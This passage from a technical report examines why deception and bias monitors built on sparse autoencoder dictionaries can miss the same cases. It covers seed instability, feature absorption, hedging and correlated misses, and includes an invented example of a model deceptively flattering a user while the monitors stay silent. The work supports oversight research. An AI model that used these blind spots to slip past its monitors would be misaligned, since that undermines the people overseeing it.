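The first term on the right is the joint failure rate under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult, so independently written programs fail independently only in that case. For monitors, θ(x) is the proportion of monitors a developer might have trained that would miss case x. In the common-cause formula, θ takes two values, a and b.

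The effect can be very large. In a made-up example from Littlewood and colleagues, every program handles 99% of the inputs correctly, and the remaining inputs range from fairly easy to very hard. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail 0.0034% of the time, but they actually both fail 0.37% of the time, more than 100 times as often. A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that programs fail independently. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, 17 programs deciding by majority vote are needed to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, while the independence formula gives five.

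Experiments have also found dependent failures. In one, described by Littlewood and colleagues, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written programs on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

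Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

joint failure rate = (average of θ_A)·(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Suppose half the bad cases are long documents and half are in Swahili. Type A monitors miss 20% of the long documents and none of the Swahili cases, and type B monitors do the reverse. Every monitor therefore misses 10% overall. Two type A monitors miss 2% of cases together, twice the 1% that independence predicts, while a type A and a type B monitor never miss the same case. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this kind of negative covariance in a real application. They conclude that engineers have to measure the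 dependence between versions, however those versions were developed.

Joint misses above the independent level are therefore normal even for monitors that share nothing, and finding them among monitors on one dictionary does not show that the dictionary is at fault. To show that, a tester needs a control group of monitors with separate representations, scored on the same cases. If the tester also varies the training examples, comparing four kinds of pairs can separate the possible causes:

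| Representation | Recipe for training examples | Possible sources of excess joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Different | Hard cases |
| Separate | Same | Hard cases, a shared misleading cue |
| Shared | Different | Hard cases, the shared representation |
| Shared | Same | All three |

For example, the difference between the last row and the second estimates the effect of sharing the representation when the training recipe is the same. The comparison is fair only if both groups of monitors have similar miss rates, because J and the largest possible ρ both depend on miss rates. The control monitors may also share more than the tester intends. Probes on raw activations don't use the dictionary but still depend on the monitored model, so a fault in that model's activations would affect both groups and look like a hard case.

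Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards by searching for prompts that would get a chat model to comply with 100 harmful requests, and recorded which requests got past each safeguard. As a baseline, they also ran the search twice with no safeguard. Those two runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a detectably higher correlation. Without the baseline, a correlation near 0.6 between two safeguards would have looked like strong evidence of a shared weakness.

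### Correlated scores and correlated misses

Since joint misses are expensive to count, a developer might compare the monitors' scores instead. For linear probes, the directions and the spread of the data determine how strongly the scores correlate. Let s₁ = w₁·x + b₁ and s₂ = w₂·x + b₂ be the scores of two probes on the activation x. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each number in x varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. The constants b₁ and b₂ don't affect how the scores vary, so the covariance of the scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂ and their variances are w₁ᵀΣw₁ and w₂ᵀΣw₂. Dividing as before gives

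correlation of s₁ and s₂ = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, except that Σ gives more weight to the dimensions in which the data vary most. Ying and colleagues called it the Mahalanobis cosine similarity and used it to compare their truth probes. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) later explained why it predicts how well a probe transfers to new data.

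The ordinary cosine between two directions can be a misleading guide to the correlation between their scores. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated dimensions, with a variance of 100 in the first and 1 in the second. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98 because both depend almost entirely on the first dimension. The directions (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but their scores are uncorrelated. Real activations also vary much more in some dimensions than in others. In the truthfulness data, nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

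The formula shows that a shared basis doesn't by itself make scores correlated. If the deception monitor reads one basis direction, the bias monitor reads another, and the activations' projections onto the two are uncorrelated, then the scores are uncorrelated too. The same holds for two features of one dictionary, with the covariance of the feature strengths in place of Σ. However, a basis of r directions can produce at most r scores that are all uncorrelated with one another. Conversely, two probes trained separately on raw activations share no basis or dictionary, but they may still end up with almost the same direction.

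Nor do correlated scores necessarily mean correlated misses. If two monitors both work, both scores are high on bad cases and low on harmless ones, and this alone correlates them. For a data set that is half bad and half harmless, Ying and colleagues split the covariance into two parts:

Σ = Σ_within + ¼δδᵀ

Here Σ_within is the average covariance inside the two groups, and δ is the difference between the average bad activation and the average harmless one. The second part reflects how well the monitors separate the groups. Suppose two monitors' scores each average +2 on bad cases and −2 on harmless ones, with random variation of variance 1 that is independent between the monitors. Over the whole data set, the scores have a correlation of 0.8. But with a threshold of zero, each monitor misses 2.3% of bad cases, and both miss the same case 0.05% of the time, as expected if their errors on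 bad cases were independent. The relevant covariance for shared misses is therefore the covariance among bad cases alone.

Even the correlation between monitors' scores on bad cases can understate the risk of shared failure, because misses depend on the low end of the scores and a correlation summarizes the whole range. In the example of the encoder that garbles 2% of cases, suppose scores on bad cases follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A fault that raises each monitor's miss rate from 5% to 90% then lowers its scores by about 2.9. Because the fault is rare, the correlation between any two monitors' scores on bad cases is only 0.14, yet all three monitors miss together almost 50 times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

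## Does training a dictionary again give the same features?

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. Two runs with the same activations and settings but different seeds can produce different dictionaries. A feature that a deception monitor relies on may therefore have no counterpart in a dictionary trained with another seed, and which cases the monitor misses may also depend on the seed.

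### Why a dictionary need not be unique

Two dictionaries can contain the same directions in a different order, which is harmless once someone has matched the entries. A more serious problem arises when different sets of directions describe the activations equally well. Suppose a model encodes some related concepts in a flat plane in activation space, and the data cover the plane evenly. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point. Directions at 0°, 120° and 240° are enough, and so are directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set rebuilds every point exactly with at most two active features, so training could produce either one. Yet every direction in one set is at least 60° away from every direction in the other, so a monitor that reads the 0° feature would have no matching feature in the other dictionary.

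Under strict conditions, retraining must give the same features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem to TopK SAEs. If two SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly, and different codes always give different activations, then with enough data both must learn the same directions, apart from order and scale. In a synthetic test with 16 true features, TopK SAEs came close to this ideal. But real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, and the theorem requires an astronomical number of examples for a dictionary with thousands of features.

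### How many features come back

To compare two runs, researchers have to pair up their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They paired features once by encoder weights, which determine when a feature activates, and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. A cosine of 0.7 means an angle of about 45°, which is unlikely to occur by chance because two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart.

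The first two SAEs had 32,768 features each and were trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs raised the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight.

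Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. If a developer finds no feature for some kind of misconduct, the model may still represent the concept, and another run might have found one.

Larger dictionaries tend to be less reproducible. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares runs at three sizes, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports on a 15-feature dictionary that its authors retrained five times. These studies used different models and slightly different matching rules, but the trend also appears within single studies:

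| Features in the dictionary | Share with a match in another run | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.3% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
| 512 | 91.8% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| about 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

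The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, far more than any in the table. But it was a ReLU SAE with a penalty on feature strength, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs of that type share more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even when equally sparse. Song and colleagues found the reverse in their synthetic test, where the average cosine with the true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for ReLU. Later work on real activations supports Paulo and Belrose.

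### Stable features, unstable features and shared subspaces

Comparing two runs can't show whether a feature is missing from one of them by chance or is missing from nearly all runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For every feature in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature. They called a feature stable if the share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable, and the average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%.

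In a ReLU SAE with a strength penalty and about as many active features as the TopK SAE, 81% of the features were stable and 0.3% were unstable. But it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. A developer who chooses the more reproducible design may therefore lose information that a monitor needs.

Unstable features were less important to the language model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to next-word prediction than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable features. This is mildly reassuring, because deception and bias are not surface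 patterns. But misconduct is also rare in ordinary text, and Barez and colleagues note that rare or context-specific features vary the most between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues did not examine misconduct features separately, so it's unclear whether those features are stable.

Individual unstable features rarely came back, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not random noise either. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features described another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did. The team reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The learned features for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs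 had found the plane but divided it up differently from run to run, as in the example with the 60° angles.

Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. By their measure, the region the unstable features share also covers roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing the region isn't enough to locate a particular concept within it.

Still, the result favours monitors that weight many features over monitors that use only one. In the plane example, the second dictionary has no 0° feature, but weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.5 on its 60°, 180° and 300° features recover an activation's position along the 0° axis exactly. A developer can rebuild the same monitor on a different dictionary by retraining the weights.

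A matching direction is useful to a monitor only if the feature also activates on the same text. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, using TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Across tokens, the activation strengths of a stable feature and its match in another run had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The share of features that were stable across three seeds fell from 64% with 64 features active at once to 3% with 256.

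Lim and colleagues also found that a developer can estimate a feature's stability without retraining the dictionary each time. A predictor using six statistics from a single training run separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869. The most informative statistic was a feature's closeness to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, and features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear after retraining. A developer still has to fit the predictor once on dictionaries trained from several seeds, and it worked less well on a different family of models.

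In all three studies, each run processed the training data in the same order, so the results isolate the effect of the starting weights. A developer who retrains a dictionary on new data would probably see less agreement.

### Why the most important features can be the least reproducible

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in seven of ten models, the features that matter most to the model were harder to find again than features chosen at random, although they should be the easiest. They ranked features by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

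They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Because of them, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the models' middle layers lay along a single direction. Suppose this dominant component is (10, 0, 0) at some token. One feature with the direction (1, 0, 0) can reconstruct it. Two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can also reconstruct it, each at a strength of about 8.3, because their second components cancel. Another run may use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), each of which has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with either feature in the first pair. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so its training doesn't favor any of these solutions.

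The example also shows why such features seem important. Setting one feature in the pair to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which distorts the activation. In the four models where Delisle and Tan tested this, removing only the sideways part of a feature's contribution did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution.

A penalty on total strength favours the single aligned feature, which needs a strength of 10, over the pair, which needs about 16.7. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. They also removed the dominant component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, which raised the share in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44–68% of features had a match, so most of the ordinary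 dependence on the seed remained.

A developer who chooses which features to watch by their measured importance could therefore end up with features that appeared by chance. The researchers who monitored Claude Mythos Preview's training instead chose features by contrasting texts, which should avoid this problem. Massive activations can also make a dictionary look more complete than it is. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most of what a monitor looks for would have to be.

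### The same directions can give different codes

Two runs may learn the same directions but produce different codes, and a monitor reads the codes. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data are certain to produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the features. They prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations just as accurately but activates different features on some inputs. The codes become nearly unique if reconstruction is good, the data are varied enough, and the features that occur together are nearly at right angles.

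In their measurements, two TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.81 between matched directions, close to the 0.80 that Song and colleagues reported as evidence that high consistency is achievable. Yet the overlap between the sets of active features (the number active in both codes divided by the number active in either) averaged only 0.40. With 40 active features per code, the two codes share about 23.

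Nelson and colleagues tried to close the gap by allowing negative strengths, penalizing features that are active together but not at right angles, and using an encoder that refines its answer in several steps. On one synthetic data set, the three changes together raised the overlap from 0.11 to nearly 1. On Pythia-160M, negative strengths alone raised it to 0.63, but adding the penalty lowered it to 0.53, and adding the multi-step encoder lowered it further, to 0.38. The last version had the lowest reconstruction error, so a developer choosing by that measure would have chosen the dictionary with the least reproducible codes.

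In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) drop the encoder and instead solve a small optimization problem for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, their dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent and their codes 35.9% more consistent than the average of six SAE designs. Solving a new problem for every token takes more computation than one encoder pass, which matters for a monitor that has to run on all traffic.

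Other methods change the training. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction, which makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on large weights, and the share of live features that met a strict matching test across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most features died during training, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one comparison. The remaining features recur more reliably across seeds, but nobody has checked whether the lost ones included any that an oversight monitor would need.

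### What a monitor inherits from one run

Suppose three monitors each read a single feature, and the developer retrains the dictionary with a new seed. If each feature independently has a 0.75 probability of reappearing, the average for GPT-2, all three will reappear in 42% of new runs (0.75³). The developer would have to search for replacements, set new thresholds and repeat the tests. The current monitors' misses may also depend partly on the seed. An encoder trained with another seed might have activated the bias feature on a rejection letter that the present one misses.

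The training seed can also affect how well a dictionary works in use. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a model of astronomical data with dictionary directions. Three dictionaries that differed only in seed scored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%, and reconstruction quality did not predict which would do well. Monitoring is a different task from steering, but it also depends on having the right direction. Benchmarks may not help in choosing a dictionary either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) compared four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and on several scores the best variant was different for each seed.

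Developers can reduce the risk by monitoring only features that recur across training runs. They can train a few dictionaries and keep the monitors whose features have matches, or use a predictor like that of Lim and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The drawback for oversight is that all these filters may discard a rare feature that only one run found.

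### Could a second dictionary catch what the first one misses?

Dependence on the seed might also be useful. A developer could train two dictionaries with different seeds, build a deception monitor on each from the same labelled examples, and send a case to a reviewer whenever the monitors disagree. If one monitor misses a case because of its dictionary's seed, the other may catch it. This helps only to the extent that the monitors miss different cases, which different features do not guarantee. Two monitors that each weight many features could use entirely different dictionary entries and still compute nearly the same score.

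No published study appears to have measured whether monitors built on dictionaries with different seeds miss different cases. The closest test is in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025), which pooled the features of eight SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. For each of four concepts, the paper trained a classifier on the one feature in the pool that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Compared with a single SAE of the same total size, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.1% for the sentiment of product reviews and from 68.2% to 71.5% for programming languages, but barely changed for news topics and the language of parliamentary documents. Each classifier read only one feature, so the gains come from having a better choice of features. The paper did not build a separate classifier on each SAE and compare their errors.

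The indirect evidence is mixed. The overlap between codes is only 0.40, so the monitors could miss different cases. But stable features and their matches activate on largely the same tokens, so two monitors that read them would probably miss many of the same cases. The check may therefore be least useful for the features that a developer has most reason to trust. Monitors that read unstable features would disagree more often, but many of the disagreements could be false alarms.

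If each monitor misses 10% of bad cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.9, then by the joint-miss formula the second monitor catches only 9% of the cases the first one misses. If the correlation is 0.3, it catches 63%. The 0.90 that Lim and colleagues measured is a correlation between feature strengths on ordinary tokens, not between misses.

Measuring how often monitors miss the same cases would be fairly simple. A tester could train several dictionaries with different seeds, build the same monitor on each from identical labelled examples, set every threshold to give the same false positive rate, and count joint misses on known bad cases. The tester could then compare these results with pairs of monitors that share a dictionary but learn from different samples of the labelled data. If the pairs with different seeds had fewer joint misses, at similar individual miss rates, a second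 dictionary would be worth training, but the monitors would still share any faults in the model's activations and in the labelled examples.

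## What do feature splitting and absorption do to monitors?

Even if every training run produced the same dictionary, monitors that use it could still miss the same cases. The training objective rewards codes with few active features, and one way to get such a code is to leave a broad feature inactive on some inputs it appears to cover. A new seed may change which inputs are affected, but the incentive remains.

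Feature splitting happens when one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for mathematics might split into one for algebra and one for geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase L and another for tokens that start with a capital L. They don't regard this as a serious problem, since both features are easy to find and a monitor can read both. But finding all the pieces takes longer as dictionaries grow. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that splitting can continue until every training example has its own feature, which is an optimal solution if the dictionary is wide enough.

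Feature absorption is harder to notice. A feature appears to track a broad concept but doesn't activate in some cases because a narrower feature activates instead. People usually interpret a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, which never include the absorbed cases.

### Why training silences the broad feature

Suppose a model encodes a broad property as the direction b and a narrow property as the direction n, where b and n are perpendicular unit vectors. The narrow property never occurs without the broad one, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The activation is therefore b when only the broad property is present and b + n when both are.

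An honest dictionary contains the directions b and n. It codes b + n with both features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. Another dictionary contains b and the merged direction b + n, and it codes the same input with the merged feature alone:

| Activation | Honest code (broad, narrow) | Absorbed code (broad, merged) |
|---|---|---|
| b | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b + n | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly, but the second needs only one active feature for b + n. Its encoder subtracts the narrow direction from the broad one, so the broad feature is off for b + n, where (b − n)·(b + n) = 0, but still on for b, where (b − n)·b = 1.

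Chanin and colleagues prove that every step towards absorption pays. Let δ run from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully absorbed), with b − δn as the broad feature's encoder and n + δb as the other feature's direction. The reconstruction stays perfect for every δ. If a share p of inputs has both properties and a share r has only the broad one, the average total strength is

p(2 − δ) + r

This falls steadily as δ rises. The penalty in the proof depends only on strengths. The penalty for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries also depends on the merged direction's length, √2, so full absorption lowers it from 2 to 1.41. In a TopK SAE, a merged feature frees one of the k places for another feature. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a toy TopK SAE.

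They also trained an SAE on four synthetic properties. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one property (the narrow one) occurred only alongside another (the broad one). Absorption was partial when the broad property varied in strength. With both properties at full strength, the broad feature activated at 0.22 instead of 1, and it didn't activate at all when the broad property fell to 0.75. Absorption still occurred when the narrow property came with the broad one only 95% of the time, with the broad feature dropping to 0.67 on inputs with both.

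### How one gap reaches several monitors

In an invented example, a dictionary has a deception feature and a feature for insincere flattery, and the flattery feature has absorbed deception, so the deception feature doesn't fire on insincere flattery. Three monitors read the deception feature. One uses it alone, one combines it with a finance feature to flag investment fraud, and one combines it with a feature for emotional appeals to flag manipulation. A user plans to put her savings into a friend's failing restaurant. The model has worked out that she will lose the money, but it warmly tells her that she has a rare gift for business. All three monitors should flag this answer, but none of them does, because the deception feature is at zero.

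If 5% of deceptive answers are flattery of this kind, every monitor that requires the deception feature will miss those 5%, no matter how many monitors there are. In the common-cause formula, q is 0.05 and a is 1. Lowering the thresholds can help with partial absorption, but not when the feature's strength is exactly zero. Harmless traffic won't reveal the problem either, because an inactive feature causes no false alarms.

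Absorption can also make monitors that read different features fail together. Suppose the dictionary has a narrow feature for rejecting a woman on a pretext, which is always both biased and deceptive. Representing such a letter with separate features requires three to be active, but a merged feature requires only one, so the incentive to merge is even stronger. Neither the bias feature nor the deception feature would then activate on that letter. This example is also hypothetical, but Chanin and colleagues think that the feature for the word "short" in one real dictionary probably absorbed several other concepts besides the initial S.

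### The first-letter experiments

Measuring absorption requires a property whose true value is known for every input, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave the model Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the raw activations as a reference. They looked for the best-matching feature in each of the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

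They graded both with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that are flagged) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. No dictionary scored as high as the probes. Features in the sparsest dictionaries tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in the least sparse tended to have low precision and high recall. A monitor built on a very sparse dictionary might therefore have a reassuringly low false positive rate while missing many cases.

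One feature in layer 3 seemed to detect an initial S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe's S direction as the main feature's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Zeroing this feature impaired the model's answer far more than zeroing any other, but had no significant effect once the S component was removed from its direction. The information about the initial S was still in the code, but under a feature that a person would label "short".

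To calculate an absorption rate, the researchers first found the main features for a letter, including any split ones. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these features. They counted one of these words as absorbed if zeroing one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. Finally, they divided the number of absorbed words by the number of words with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

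Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure is conservative because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the property together. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, uses a revised version that counts both. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used that suite and reported a rate of 0.49 for a standard dictionary with 40 active features per token.

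Chanin and colleagues name bias and deception as areas where absorption would matter, but they measured it only for spelling. Every word has a first letter, while deception is rare and much harder to define, so the rate of 0.49 for letters is not an estimate of the rate for deception.

### What a probe over the whole dictionary can repair

In the toy case, a probe that gives weight 1 to both the broad and the merged feature scores 1 on b and 1 on b + n, so it detects the broad property every time. A probe can also correct partial absorption, where the broad feature has strength 1 − δ on b + n, because a weight of δ on the other feature restores the total to 1. A monitor that reads only the broad feature can't recover the missing δ.

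The repair is only partial with real dictionaries. A probe learns to weight the flattery feature only if its labelled examples include deceptive flattery. Otherwise, the deception feature alone is enough to fit the labels, and the probe misses deceptive flattery just as that feature does. The flattery feature may also activate on sincere praise, in which case weighting it causes false alarms.

There may also be too many absorbing features to find. Chanin and colleagues found that, for the letter L in one dictionary, a probe on two features had an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe on one, because the letter's feature had split into one for lowercase and one for capitals. Each further feature added less than 0.01. A feature that absorbs a single word improves the average score very little, so a training method that favours few weights will tend to leave it out.

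Developers can look for such gaps by adapting the absorption measure. They can train a probe on raw activations, run it on known bad cases, and list the cases that the probe flags but the dictionary feature misses. The same list is useful for every monitor that reads the feature.

### How the wrong sparsity level mixes features

The developer of an SAE chooses how many features are active on an average token, a number often written L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that a low L0 damages the features themselves. In one toy model, five properties were each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average, and the first tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an average of two active features learned all five properties correctly. With an average of 1.8, the features for the other four properties each included some of the first. When the first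 property instead tended to occur without the others, these four features each included a negative amount of it.

Training favours this mixing because it lowers the reconstruction error. In a larger toy model with 50 properties, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE limited to five active features had an error of 2.73. A dictionary with the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so a developer comparing the two by error would have rejected the correct one. Allowing too many active features also caused mixing, but many features remained correct, whereas allowing too few affected all of them.

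Monitors that share a dictionary also share its sparsity level (how many features are active per token), which may not suit all of them. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, small probes on dictionary features worked best with about 200 features active per token, and many public dictionaries have fewer than 100. However, the first-letter features in Gemma Scope were cleanest with roughly 25 to 100 active. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that the same number of active features can be too low for some features and too high for others.

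Mixing might affect several monitors at once. Suppose deception, bias and biological weapons all rarely occur in program code in the SAE's training text. At a low sparsity level, the encoders for all three features could learn to subtract some of the "code" direction. If each subtracts 0.4 times that direction, a deceptive comment in a program activates the deception feature at 0.6 instead of 1, and the other two features weaken in the same way. All three monitors would then miss more cases whenever the model writes code. This is a prediction from the toy models, and the study did not test monitors.

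A TopK dictionary can also leave a feature inactive despite its positive score, because other features score higher and take all k places. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A deception feature might therefore activate on a plain lie but stay inactive when the same token also strongly activates many other features.

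Using a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption creates another problem, because an SAE with too few features mixes properties together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. In their simplest case, an SAE with only one feature to represent a broad and a narrow property learned a blend of the two. They then tested dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging was much worse in the small dictionaries, but even the largest had some.

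### What happens away from the training data

Dorrell derives splitting and absorption from the training objective without assuming how the data arose. The main result is a condition that every pair of features in an optimal dictionary must meet. Let z be the strength of the second feature on an input and m its average strength, and suppose that it is sometimes zero. Take only the inputs where the first feature is off, and find the lowest and highest values of

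(z − m)/m

If θ is the angle between the two features' directions, −cos θ must lie between those two values.

Dorrell's example is a feature for dogs and one for labradors. The labrador feature is always zero when the dog feature is off, so the expression is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ to be 1, so both features have the same direction and are really one feature. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both. Absorption avoids this by turning the dog feature into one for dogs other than labradors. The labrador feature is now sometimes active while the dog feature is off. If it is active at full strength on 1% of inputs, the expression ranges from −1 to 99, and any angle is allowed. Splitting works similarly by using a separate feature for each breed.

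Dorrell tested the condition on a dictionary for one layer of GPT-2, trained on English web text. On that kind of text, none of about 14 million pairs among 3,700 features violated it. English Wikipedia also produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and program code did. Violations also became more common when Dorrell applied the dictionary to layers farther from the original one.

Many of the violating pairs had become nested. A feature for French loan words, which is rare in English text, fired so often on French Wikipedia that it was active wherever a feature for "as" or "like" was. In code, a feature for stray spaces responded to indentation. It was active wherever a second feature was, one that represented islands and beaches in web text but responded to deeply nested code. A monitor's label for a feature may therefore be wrong on unfamiliar data, and every monitor that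 uses the dictionary receives that data at the same time.

An operator could count violations on current traffic without any labels, and Dorrell proposes this as an easy way to detect that a dictionary no longer fits its data. But the count doesn't show how many bad cases a monitor misses. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derived them for an idealized objective that ignores the limits of the encoder. Passing the test doesn't rule out absorption, because absorption is one way a dictionary comes to satisfy the conditions.

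### Matryoshka dictionaries

The best-known fix changes the training objective. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 features, with dictionaries made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536. The training objective adds up the five reconstruction errors.

In the toy case, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the broad feature. If that feature does not activate on b + n, the dictionary reconstructs nothing and the squared error is 2. If it activates, only n is missing and the error is 1. Failing to activate now adds 1 to the error, which outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty unless that penalty is large.

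Bussmann and colleagues compared the two designs on Gemma 2 2B with 40 active features per token:

| | Matryoshka | Standard (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary had a feature for female words that activated on "Lily". In a larger standard dictionary with a separate feature for "Lily", the female-words feature no longer activated on that name. A Matryoshka dictionary had both a "Lily" feature and a feature for female names that still activated on "Lily". Matryoshka dictionaries took about 50% longer to train. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models use a Matryoshka objective.

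Later work found that Matryoshka SAEs mix features because their innermost dictionary is small. In the toy case, the one broad feature can lower its error further by tilting towards n. *Feature Hedging* calls this mixing hedging, and describes Matryoshka SAEs as trading absorption for it. Changing the weights of the nested errors gave a better balance but eliminated neither problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features in another training run.

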